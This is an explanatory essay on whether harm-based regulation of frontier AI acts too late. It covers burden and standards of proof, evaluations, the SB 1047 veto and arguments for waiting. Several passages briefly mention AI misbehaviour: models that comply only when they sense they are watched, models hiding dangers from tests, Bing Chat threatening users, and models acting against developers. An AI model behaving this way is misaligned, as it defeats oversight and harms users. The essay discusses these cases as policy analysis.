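# The proof-of-harm trap in harm-based regulation of frontier AI

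## What is harm-based regulation, and who has to prove what?

Under harm-based regulation, the state may restrict a product only after showing that it causes, or is likely to cause, harm. Until then, companies may keep selling it. The proof-of-harm trap is the objection that a regulator who must first prove danger can act only after the harm they are supposed to prevent has happened. Critics of current AI policy raise this objection about frontier AI. Their opponents would rather wait for evidence than restrict a useful technology on a guess.

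Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can list in advance everything people will do with it.

US state legislators introduced over 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Journalists call all of these "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes or rogue AI systems, and Curl and Rozenshtein object that the label is too imprecise to be useful. The label also obscures how each bill divides the burden of proof between the state and the companies.

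### Acting before harm and acting after it

Some regulators act before a product reaches the public, by requiring a licence or by carrying out premarket review, an official examination that a product must undergo before its maker may sell or release it. Others act once the product is in use, through bans, recalls and fines, while injured people bring lawsuits. Lawyers call the first approach *ex ante* and the second *ex post*. Many products face both. For example, a drug company needs approval to sell a drug and may still have to recall it.

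For AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how an *ex ante* regime might grow in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, the long computations that produce a model. As models became more capable, companies would also have to submit a risk assessment before each run, perhaps as a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, like those that builders of nuclear power plants already file. Eventually, particular runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments do now. This last stage resembles what advocates call affirmative safety, in which the developer must show that risks are below a set level before proceeding.

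*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, takes the opposite view. It criticizes the European model of AI law for treating the tool as suspect instead of looking at the harm it caused, and points out that existing law already covers discrimination and unfair trade practices, whatever their source.

Somebody still has to trace the injury to the AI system. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that people who suffer discrimination by an AI system may struggle to prove it, or even to recognise it. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski adds in *The Developing Law of AI* that some AI harms are still only risks of future harm, which gives a litigant little to sue over. She counts this as a reason for regulation. But *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that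 AI systems behave in unforeseen ways and depend too much on context for rules set in advance to be enough, and that scholars have neglected what should happen after harm occurs.

### Who bears the burden of proof

People who argue about "proof of harm" tend to conflate three questions: who has to prove something, what they have to prove, and how strong the proof has to be. A legislature can change the answer to any one of these without changing the others.

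The term "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to produce evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is closely balanced. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a textbook's description of the term as one of the "slipperiest" in law because it covers both duties.

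In that case, the administrative judge's ruling changed when the burden of persuasion moved. Brian Schaffer was a Maryland pupil with learning disabilities. His parents thought the public school's plan for him was inadequate, so they enrolled him in a private school and asked the district to pay. After three days of evidence, the judge found the case close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. When a federal court assigned the burden to the district, the judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court then put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in the Court's opinion that very few cases are so evenly balanced. In most disputes, then, the burden of persuasion doesn't affect the outcome. It should matter more for a new technology with a short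 record, where the evidence is usually inconclusive.

American law by default places the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the present state of affairs. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to federal agencies in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). It struck down the Labor Department's practice of awarding benefits to sick miners and injured dockworkers when the evidence for and against a claim was equal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make decisions, the burden in formal hearings falls on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise.

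Who bears the burden of proof therefore largely depends on whether the law allows sales by default. If companies may sell a product freely, an agency that seeks an order against it must make the case for that order, whereas if companies need permission to sell, they must make the case for getting it. A licensing law thus shifts the burden of proof to the company, even if its drafters never use the phrase.

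The usual reason for shifting the burden of proof to AI providers is that they know more about their models than regulators do. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning in several proposals. Schaffer's parents made the same argument about the school district. The Supreme Court called it their most plausible argument but rejected it, because Congress had already given parents the right to see the school's records and obtain an independent assessment of their child. Access to information can therefore serve part of the purpose of shifting the burden. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* surveys liability reforms, some of which would shift the burden only partway, by having a court presume an AI system defective and leaving the developer to rebut the presumption.

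### How strong the proof must be

The standard of proof sets how sure the decision-maker has to be. The U.S. Supreme Court described three levels in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). In an ordinary civil suit, the party with the burden needs a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning its claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. The "clear and convincing" evidence standard falls between these two, and courts use it in fraud and deportation cases, among others. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the choice of standard divides the risk of error between the two sides. If a regulator has to meet a higher standard before it can restrict a product, it will impose fewer needless restrictions but leave a larger number of dangerous products on sale.

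Addington concerned a man whom Texas wanted to confine in a mental hospital because he was probably dangerous. His lawyers asked for the criminal standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but Burger doubted that a state could ever meet it. That standard works in criminal trials because they concern "specific, knowable facts", such as whether the accused did the act, whereas dangerousness is an expert's forecast. The justices settled on the middle level. A regulator who claims that an AI model is likely to cause harm is also making a forecast, and if the standard of proof is high enough, the regulator can't meet it until the harm has happened.

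### What the party must prove

Somebody who sues for damages must normally prove past injury: the harm happened and the defendant's product caused it. A regulator often has to prove less. Under section 45 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, may declare a practice unfair if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers". The injury must also be one that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. Likely injury is enough, then. (Congress put this test under the heading "Standard of proof", although it sets out what the Commission must show and not how strongly, so the confusion is not confined to laymen.)

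Other statutes go further and accept proof of risk, meaning a chance of harm that is serious enough to act on even if the harm will probably never occur in a given case. "Proof of harm" in law therefore rarely means only proof of past injury.

### One leaf under two rules

Stevia is a South American plant whose leaves contain compounds 200 to 300 times sweeter than sugar. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the leaf as a dietary supplement but not in ordinary food, even though the evidence about it is the same in both cases.

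Until 1958, a food additive was lawful unless the FDA produced evidence against it, as *Government Repudiation of Americans' Safety* (2020) recounts. Congress then reversed this rule. Under section 348 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, an additive now generally counts as unsafe until the FDA has issued a regulation on its safe use, and the agency may not issue one if the data "fails to establish" that the use will be safe. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines safety as a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the substance is not harmful.

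Stevia leaf has not met that test. The current version of *Import Alert 45-06* (2026) allows FDA staff to detain shipments of the leaf, its crude extracts and foods that contain them because of "inadequate toxicological information". The agency reports no injuries and makes no finding that the leaf is poisonous.

Congress wrote a different rule for supplements in 1994. Section 342 of the same U.S. Code title places the burden of proof on the United States "on each element", so the government has to show, for instance, that a supplement presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury". Missing toxicology data does not prove such a risk, so the leaf can be imported as a supplement even though the same lack of data keeps it out of bottled tea. If the supplement's label describes the leaf as a sweetener, however, FDA staff treat it as a food additive again and may detain it.

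The difference affected the market for stevia. The FDA banned stevia imports in 1991 and readmitted the plant in 1995, but only as a supplement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bitter dispute over an all-natural sweetener* reports that the number of US suppliers grew from one in 1994 to more than 50 by 1999, with sales of about $10 million. Companies have since met the standard for food with highly purified extracts, which are at least 95% sweet compounds, after sending the FDA notices about their safety, but the leaf itself still hasn't met it.

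Neither outcome shows whether the leaf is safe. Either the food rule has kept a harmless sweetener out of food for decades, or the supplement rule has let people swallow a harmful one for nearly as long.

For new supplement ingredients, however, Congress required the government to prove only that there is "inadequate information" to provide reasonable assurance against a significant risk. The government still bears the burden of proof, but showing a gap in the data is a much easier task. Congress thus got much of the effect of moving the burden to the manufacturer.

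### Evidence of harm that has not happened

The proof-of-harm trap can arise even under statutes that accept likely harm or risk, partly because of how regulators use them in practice. The Congressional Research Service observes in *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* that the FDA generally takes no action on a food or supplement until something goes wrong with a product on the market. It could act on risk alone. A power to act on likely harm is useful only when officials and judges accept the evidence that harm is likely, and the dispute over AI is about what evidence they should accept. Counting only real incidents as good evidence in effect turns a rule about likely harm into a rule about past harm.

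Researchers have two main ways of producing evidence earlier. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give it a series of hacking tasks and score the results. A model organism is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait, such as deceiving its users, so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where mice and fruit flies stand in for other species. Food law offers a precedent for relying on a stand-in. Under section 348, the U.S. Code bars approval of any additive that causes cancer in animals, with a narrow exception for animal feed, and doesn't require evidence of cancer in humans. This precedent doesn't establish whether tests on AI models predict real-world events as well as feeding studies do.

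Legislators can also avoid much of the problem by writing process rules instead of substantive ones. A substantive rule limits what developers may build or release, as the food additive law limits what manufacturers may put in food. A process rule governs how developers work and what they must record or report. To enforce a process rule, the state has to prove only that a company skipped a step, not that any model is dangerous.

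A process rule can still be drafted so that it applies only after harm occurs. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that an incident counts as serious only if it leads to a result such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The drafters wrote that definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added rules for frontier models. Under this definition, a developer whose model nearly caused a disaster would have no serious incident to report.

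## What is the argument that proof of harm comes too late?

The argument has four premises:

1. Under harm-based regulation, a regulator may restrict a product only after showing that it causes harm or is likely to.
2. For new AI risks, the evidence that could show this comes mainly from incidents, when the harm has already happened.
3. AI models improve and spread faster than regulators can gather evidence and write rules.
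4. Some of the harms that AI might cause are irreversible.

The conclusion is that harm-based regulation fails in the cases that matter most.

Writers on AI policy usually give a shorter version of this argument. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that good evidence about AI is so hard to get that waiting for clear proof of harm makes no sense.

The premise about what a regulator may do is legal, and whether it holds depends on the statute. The other premises are empirical. Researchers can check where the evidence about AI comes from, how fast models improve and how long rules take to write. A death is obviously irreversible, but it is harder to establish that a catastrophe nobody has yet seen would be. The conclusion adds the value judgment that irreversible harms matter most.

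The premises the argument needs depend on the harm. If the first incident would be irreversible, a regulator who waits for it will act too late even if AI stops advancing. The pace of AI development matters for harms that a society can repair, because it affects how many of them happen before a rule takes effect.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University in Britain described a dilemma about new technologies. Early on, a society can change a technology cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. Later the effects become clear, but by then people and businesses depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that a technology's effects become evident only as companies build it into products, sell those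 products widely and integrate them into the economy.

Collingridge wanted societies to choose technologies that they could correct after a mistake, to introduce them gradually and to limit the damage from errors. He did not conclude that companies should prove a technology safe before selling it. His approach relies on learning from experience, and it works only while mistakes do little damage. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with his work in depth.

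His approach suggests asking whether a developer can withdraw an AI model after something goes wrong. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can run a copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model and that users can more easily remove its safeguards. By Collingridge's reasoning, regulators have a stronger case for acting early on these models than on ones a company can switch off.

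### Making companies prove safety

Akash (2023) applied the argument to AI evaluations in *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Some people who worked on evaluations assumed that a model was safe if testers found no evidence of danger. Akash wanted to reverse this by requiring developers to give the government evidence that a model was safe.

He gave three reasons. First, the possible permanent destruction or disempowerment of humanity far outweighed the benefit of having safe AI a few years or decades sooner. Second, tests might miss a danger, especially in a model that had an incentive to hide it. Third, developers had more money, expertise and access to their models than outside auditors did. He compared his proposal to the FDA's approval of new drugs.

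Several commenters agreed with him about the burden but not about the FDA. One complained that the agency had often kept safe and effective medicines from patients, and suggested aviation as a better model. Another replied that drugs were the closer comparison, because too much caution in aviation mostly costs money, while regulating drugs or AI too strictly can do serious damage, as can regulating them too loosely. A third preferred the phrase "burden of evidence", because in practice a developer could say only that it had spent a certain amount of effort looking for problems and found none.

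The most serious objection was that nobody knew what a proof of safety for an AI model would look like, so literally requiring one would ban AI development. The commenter who raised this thought a looser requirement might be no better, because developers might have to file six thousand pages that only large companies could afford to produce, or prove something narrow, such as that a model never outputs a racial slur.

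This objection describes the reverse of the proof-of-harm trap. When the evidence is inconclusive, harm-based regulation can leave a dangerous model on sale, whereas Akash's proposal can keep a harmless one off the market. His choice between these errors depends on his first reason, that the losses from AI could be so much larger than the gains, so a reader who doubts that such losses are possible has little reason to accept his conclusion.

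*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes a more precise standard than proof of safety, in which a regulator would list the main risks and set an acceptable level for each. In its examples, the chance that AI-enabled biological weapons cause a major security crisis must stay below 1 in 100,000, and the chance of an unexpected economic shock must stay below 1 in 1,000. The approach is borrowed from other industries, such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The AI figures are only illustrations, and they lack a time period, which a real rule would need.

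Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about how a model behaves in tests, how its developers trained it, and how well they protect it from theft. They would also accept evidence that the developers understand what happens inside the model. In one proposed test, developers receive a set of models that give identical answers. Some of these models follow instructions only when they detect signs that somebody is watching, and the developers must identify them by examining the models' internal workings.

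At the time, no developer could have done much of this. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and that mathematical guarantees for frontier models were rare. A threshold makes the developer's task clearer than a demand for proof of safety does, but a developer who has no way to show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000 still can't release the model.

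Three campaign groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, also argued that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration quoted them in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), but it wanted those who release AI systems to prove only that the systems "perform as claimed and in a trustworthy manner". This is easier than proving that a product does no harm, because a company can choose claims it can prove.

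### The evidence dilemma

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) named this problem the "evidence dilemma", a term now common in AI policy. AI can advance suddenly, so policymakers often have to decide before much scientific evidence exists. If they act early, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all.

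In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues kept the dilemma but described the downside of acting early more strongly, warning that early measures could be "even harmful". They made no policy recommendations. Proponents of the proof-of-harm argument go further by claiming that acting too late is the worse mistake, at least for irreversible harms. Opponents reply that waiting has value of its own.

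The 2026 report also supports the premise about speed. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas major legislation usually takes years. Over about a year, AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person under ten minutes to reliably completing some that take half an hour. A law can also fall behind while officials are still writing it. Some rules identify the riskiest models by how much computation was used to train them. But developers have learned to improve a model by letting it compute for longer while it answers, and a threshold based on training may not capture this.

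Even the experts who track AI for governments have had trouble keeping up. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) announced shorter updates between its annual editions because significant changes could happen within months, sometimes weeks. These comparisons are strongest for new legislation. An agency that already has the power to act on AI needs only the evidence, so the delay may be shorter.

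Some AI developers accept part of the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For most risks, the paper recommends a strategy called "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases a technology in stages, watches for problems and then tightens its safeguards. This is close to what a harm-based regulator does. But the paper rejects this strategy for severe harms, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", because waiting to observe one would be too dangerous.

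That is a high bar, which a fatal self-driving car crash does not meet because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. Shah and colleagues leave it to society to decide where severe harm begins. They also put off work on risks that no foreseeable AI system could pose, because they expect more evidence before those risks become real. This depends on their assumption that AI won't make large, sudden jumps in ability while developers increase computation and research gradually. If AI does make such jumps, evidence about the deferred risks could also come too late.

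### Why a clean record proves little

People who want to wait to regulate frontier AI often point out that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. The strength of this evidence depends on how many past uses it covers and how many uses are still to come.

If each use of an AI model carries the same small probability *p* of a disaster, independently of other uses, the chance of getting through *n* uses without a disaster is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible after such a clean record, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

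After 10 million uses without a disaster, the upper bound is 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the next 10 billion uses would bring 3,000 disasters. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but no one can tell from the clean record.

Leading AI systems can reach 10 billion uses within months. Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using these systems every week. Even if each person used one only once a week, that would add up to 10 billion in about 14 weeks.

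But this reasoning also helps the other side. If those 10 billion uses passed without a disaster, the upper bound for the next 10 billion would be three disasters instead of 3,000. A long clean record is good evidence that disasters are rare, provided future use is similar to past use and not much greater in volume. The saying Hiscott repeats, that an absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, is therefore too strong.

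Future use of frontier AI often differs from past use. Developers release new models with new abilities, and people give them access to new tools. Criminals may also need time to discover what a model can do for them. A clean record with last year's model is therefore weak evidence about this year's, and part of the evidence has to be gathered again after each release.

The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. If each launch had the same chance of failure, nine successes could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the earlier successes as one reason engineers neglected warnings.

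Developers who have to prove safety have the same statistical problem. To show from a clean record alone that a risk is below 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a disaster. If each trial is the release of a new model, no company will ever have that many. Wasil and colleagues therefore want developers to show that they understand how their models work, instead of relying on past success.

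### How delay multiplies harm

The speed of AI could affect a regulator who waits for proof of harm. Suppose an agency must record five incidents before it can start on a rule, and the rule then takes three years to write. These numbers are only illustrative.

If one incident happens each year, the fifth comes after five years. The rule takes effect in year eight, after eight incidents have occurred.

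If the rate instead starts at one a year and doubles every six months, then after *t* years it is 4ᵗ a year, and the total so far is (4ᵗ − 1)/ln 4. The fifth incident comes after about 1.5 years, and the rule takes effect after about 4.5 years. By then there have been about 365 incidents. The agency acts three and a half years earlier than in the steady case, but about 45 times as many incidents have happened.

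The totals change if the agency needs less evidence or works faster:

| Incidents needed before work starts | Years to write the rule | Total at a steady rate | Total if the rate doubles every six months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3 | 8 | 365 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 109 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 22 |

When the rate doubles, writing the rule in one year instead of three prevents more incidents than dropping the demand for evidence altogether. In a fast-moving field, slow procedure can do as much damage as the burden of proof, which critics of harm-based regulation tend to focus on.

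The example counts every incident equally, although a regulator cares more about some than others. It also assumes that companies do nothing on their own after the first few incidents, when they may fix the problem or lose customers. And incidents may not grow at the same pace as AI's abilities. If incidents double every two years instead of every six months, the case for hurrying is much weaker.

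### Gaps in the evidence

Regulators who wait may also get a distorted picture of the risks. Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence about AI systematically neglects certain problems, for reasons that have little to do with how serious they are.

One reason is that companies disclose information selectively. In February 2023, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft worked on the faults but never published a report on their causes. The assistant could not directly hurt anyone, but other developers lost the chance to learn from the episode. Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote a business guide's warning that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. A company that follows such advice has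 less evidence to give a regulator who asks for it.

Some dangers may arise before outsiders know that a model exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a developer's own staff could misuse a model, thieves could steal it, or the model might act against its developer's wishes. A regulator who watches only products on the market would miss these dangers.

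Other effects are hard to measure. Researchers can easily test whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people, and developers can train it not to, but it may still associate different groups with different qualities in subtler ways. Laboratory tests also differ from real-world conditions. Casper and colleagues cite a review of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) meant to measure whether AI models are harmless. Many of these benchmarks mostly measured the models' general capabilities. An official who relied on such scores could mistake a more capable model for a safer one.

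Harm from unprecedented events is even harder to prove, because there are no records of such events. Dams, bridges and oil rigs have often worked normally for years before failing suddenly, and during those years nearly all the evidence was about their benefits. The same could happen with AI. But this can't show that any particular disaster is likely, since an event without precedent may be still to come or may never happen.

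Some biases may exaggerate the danger instead. Hiscott mentions the suspicion that AI executives overstate the risks of their products so that governments will turn to them for guidance. But if a regulator bears the burden of proof, every gap in the evidence counts against the regulator, including gaps the company created.

Casper and colleagues accept that a shortage of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on using certain models in certain ways. But they think it makes little sense to wait for evidence before adopting process rules, because requirements to register models, assess their risks and report incidents would produce that evidence. They also think such rules would cost companies little, since several leading developers have already promised to do some of the work.

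Critics worry that these requirements would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers that stricter rules were necessary. This is a fair reply to advocates of evidence-based policy, though it assumes officials will interpret the evidence well.

### Is harm the only source of evidence?

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that evidence comes mainly from incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, rejects the idea that policymakers can learn only from harm. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. Policymakers can also use simulations, comparisons with other industries, and tests in which experts try to make a system fail.

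Shah and colleagues give a similar example. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this by detonating a bomb, so they used theoretical analysis to rule it out.

Both examples come from physics, where scientists had a theory they could trust. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists can't yet give reliable, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, and that pre-release tests don't reliably predict what happens after release. Theory and experiment do provide evidence about AI, but it is weaker than the nuclear comparison suggests. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far to trust evaluations and model organisms.

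The Challenger disaster also shows that evidence of danger can arrive before an accident. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets without causing an accident. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, called this a warning that the equipment was not working as its designers expected. The people who could have stopped the launch did not treat the damage as a sufficient reason to do so.

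The argument that proof of harm comes too late applies mainly to risks for which the evidence is still incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues separate AI risks with established evidence of harm from those for which the evidence is incomplete but growing. Harm is established for fraud, sexual images made without a person's consent, biased results and breaches of privacy, so regulators can cite past incidents and do not need to wait for more. The evidence is still growing for AI-enabled biological attacks, large-scale disruption of the labour market and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. When the report appeared in June 2025, some experts thought that societal-scale harm from this second group was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

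The premise about evidence is therefore too strong. A better version is that, for the most severe AI risks, the evidence officials and judges will accept as sufficient comes mainly from incidents. This is a claim about institutions as well as science, and a government could change that situation by accepting other evidence.

AI companies already act on evidence that falls short of proof of harm. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result is a reason to act only for someone who has decided to treat doubt as a danger. A regulator who had to show that the same models were likely to cause harm could not have done so with those test results.

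## What is the case for waiting for evidence?

The case for waiting is that a government can also do damage by acting too early. Its rule may target the wrong risk, burden startups more than large companies, keep useful products from people who need them, and stay in force long after officials have recognised the mistake. Few people who make this case think AI is harmless, and most would accept some new rules now.

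### The veto of SB 1047

On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

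Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

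But Newsom didn't ask for proof of harm, and he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, which presumably means evidence about where its abilities are heading. A regulator could in principle produce such a forecast before anybody gets hurt.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile Newsom's message with his veto. He read the bill as mainly requiring any developer who spent $100 million on a model to publish safety protocols of its own choosing and follow them, and Newsom called for safety protocols in the message. Newsom's complaint about small models is a better reason to widen the bill than to veto it. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that SB 1047 would have stifled innovation and put California's lead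 in AI at risk.

### What an early rule can cost

A rule about how companies develop AI has to describe the technology it covers, and the technology keeps changing. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and two colleagues argued in the firm's January 2026 podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated* that past definitions of AI already look silly and that any definition creates loopholes. They would rather regulate what people do with AI.

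They also argued that uncertainty about regulation favours large companies over startups and discourages developers from releasing open models. A high spending threshold like SB 1047's is meant to avoid this by exempting startups, but it also exempts small models, which was Newsom's complaint. Covering small models to satisfy him would subject startups to the regulation again.

Delaying a useful product can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Casado points to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and to computer systems that diagnose better than doctors. If a rule holds back such a product for a year, nobody records the people it would have saved. How much this matters depends on the rule, because a ban on releasing a model delays all its uses, while a duty to publish a safety plan delays very little.

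Bad rules can also be hard to remove. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of encryption in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The US government feared that encryption would help criminals communicate in secret, so it restricted exports of encryption software, proposed mandatory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

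The effects of inaction can be just as hard to undo. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers wrote its early protocols for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to count the machines on the network but lost control of it, and it compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had warned about such weaknesses for years, but policymakers responded to individual incidents instead of reforming the system, and the flaws became locked in as the internet grew.

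### Marginal risk

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk. The term usually means the risk that AI adds to what people can do with existing tools. A chatbot that repeats bomb-making instructions any search engine can find poses little marginal risk, but one that coaches a novice through the steps where novices normally fail poses more.

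Casado himself defines it more strictly, as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift" in policy. His example is the internet worm. By that definition, a large rise in an old crime such as fraud might not count.

Casado's evidence is a list of false alarms. Many people called GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others predicted that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but he had not seen one meaningful example. A government that had restricted GPT-2 would have gained little. But he was writing in December 2024 about models much weaker than today's.

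Casado's firm invests in AI companies, and he has acknowledged the conflict of interest. He said of the policy debate, "I should be a voice, but I should not drive the conversation" (Fortune, 2024).

The idea of marginal risk is independent of his interests, but a new model's marginal risk depends on what a regulator compares it with. If officials compare each model with the one before it, each increase may look small while the total risk grows large. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this in the California report by comparing AI with earlier technologies such as search engines.

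### Risk estimates that nobody can check

Waiting is easier to defend if nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely a catastrophe is, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and a physical theory that connects small impacts to large ones. No such theory exists for how AI and its governance will develop.

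That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, while experienced forecasters gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more.

We can't use forecasters' track records to decide which of these estimates to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, so she rates a one-in-a-million disaster as one-in-a-hundred. They calculate that it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she is the worse forecaster under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, so a forecaster could exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career without being detected.

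Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justifying restrictions on the people who want them, because they argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They favour policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on their essay reasonably asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their argument undermines confident low estimates as much as confident high ones. It favours inaction only if the burden of proof already lies with the regulator, which is the point in dispute.

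### A higher standard for heavier commitments

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, including Narayanan, proposed a more flexible test in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". A more committal policy would therefore need stronger evidence. But they didn't say which policies count as highly committal or how high the standard should be, so a legislator could not use the test to decide on a particular bill.

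They asked for much less evidence to justify lighter measures. They supported more transparency from developers and suggested that a register of capable models might help. They also wanted an early warning system "as soon as possible", because they expected significantly riskier models in the near future. Finally, they proposed a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a specific dangerous capability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether AI will ever enable large cyberattacks could still agree on what to do if it did.

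Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out in autumn 2024 that this resembles the "if-then commitments" that some AI safety researchers had proposed. For example, if a model can stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer must protect it from theft and stop users from extracting such advice. The article argued that governments should immediately require companies to make and keep such commitments, without yet dictating the details, because if lawmakers start only after a model has gained a dangerous capability, the law might take another 24 months.

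The trigger in such a scheme is a capability that testers can find before anyone is hurt. This would avoid much of the proof-of-harm trap, as long as the tests detect the capability in time.

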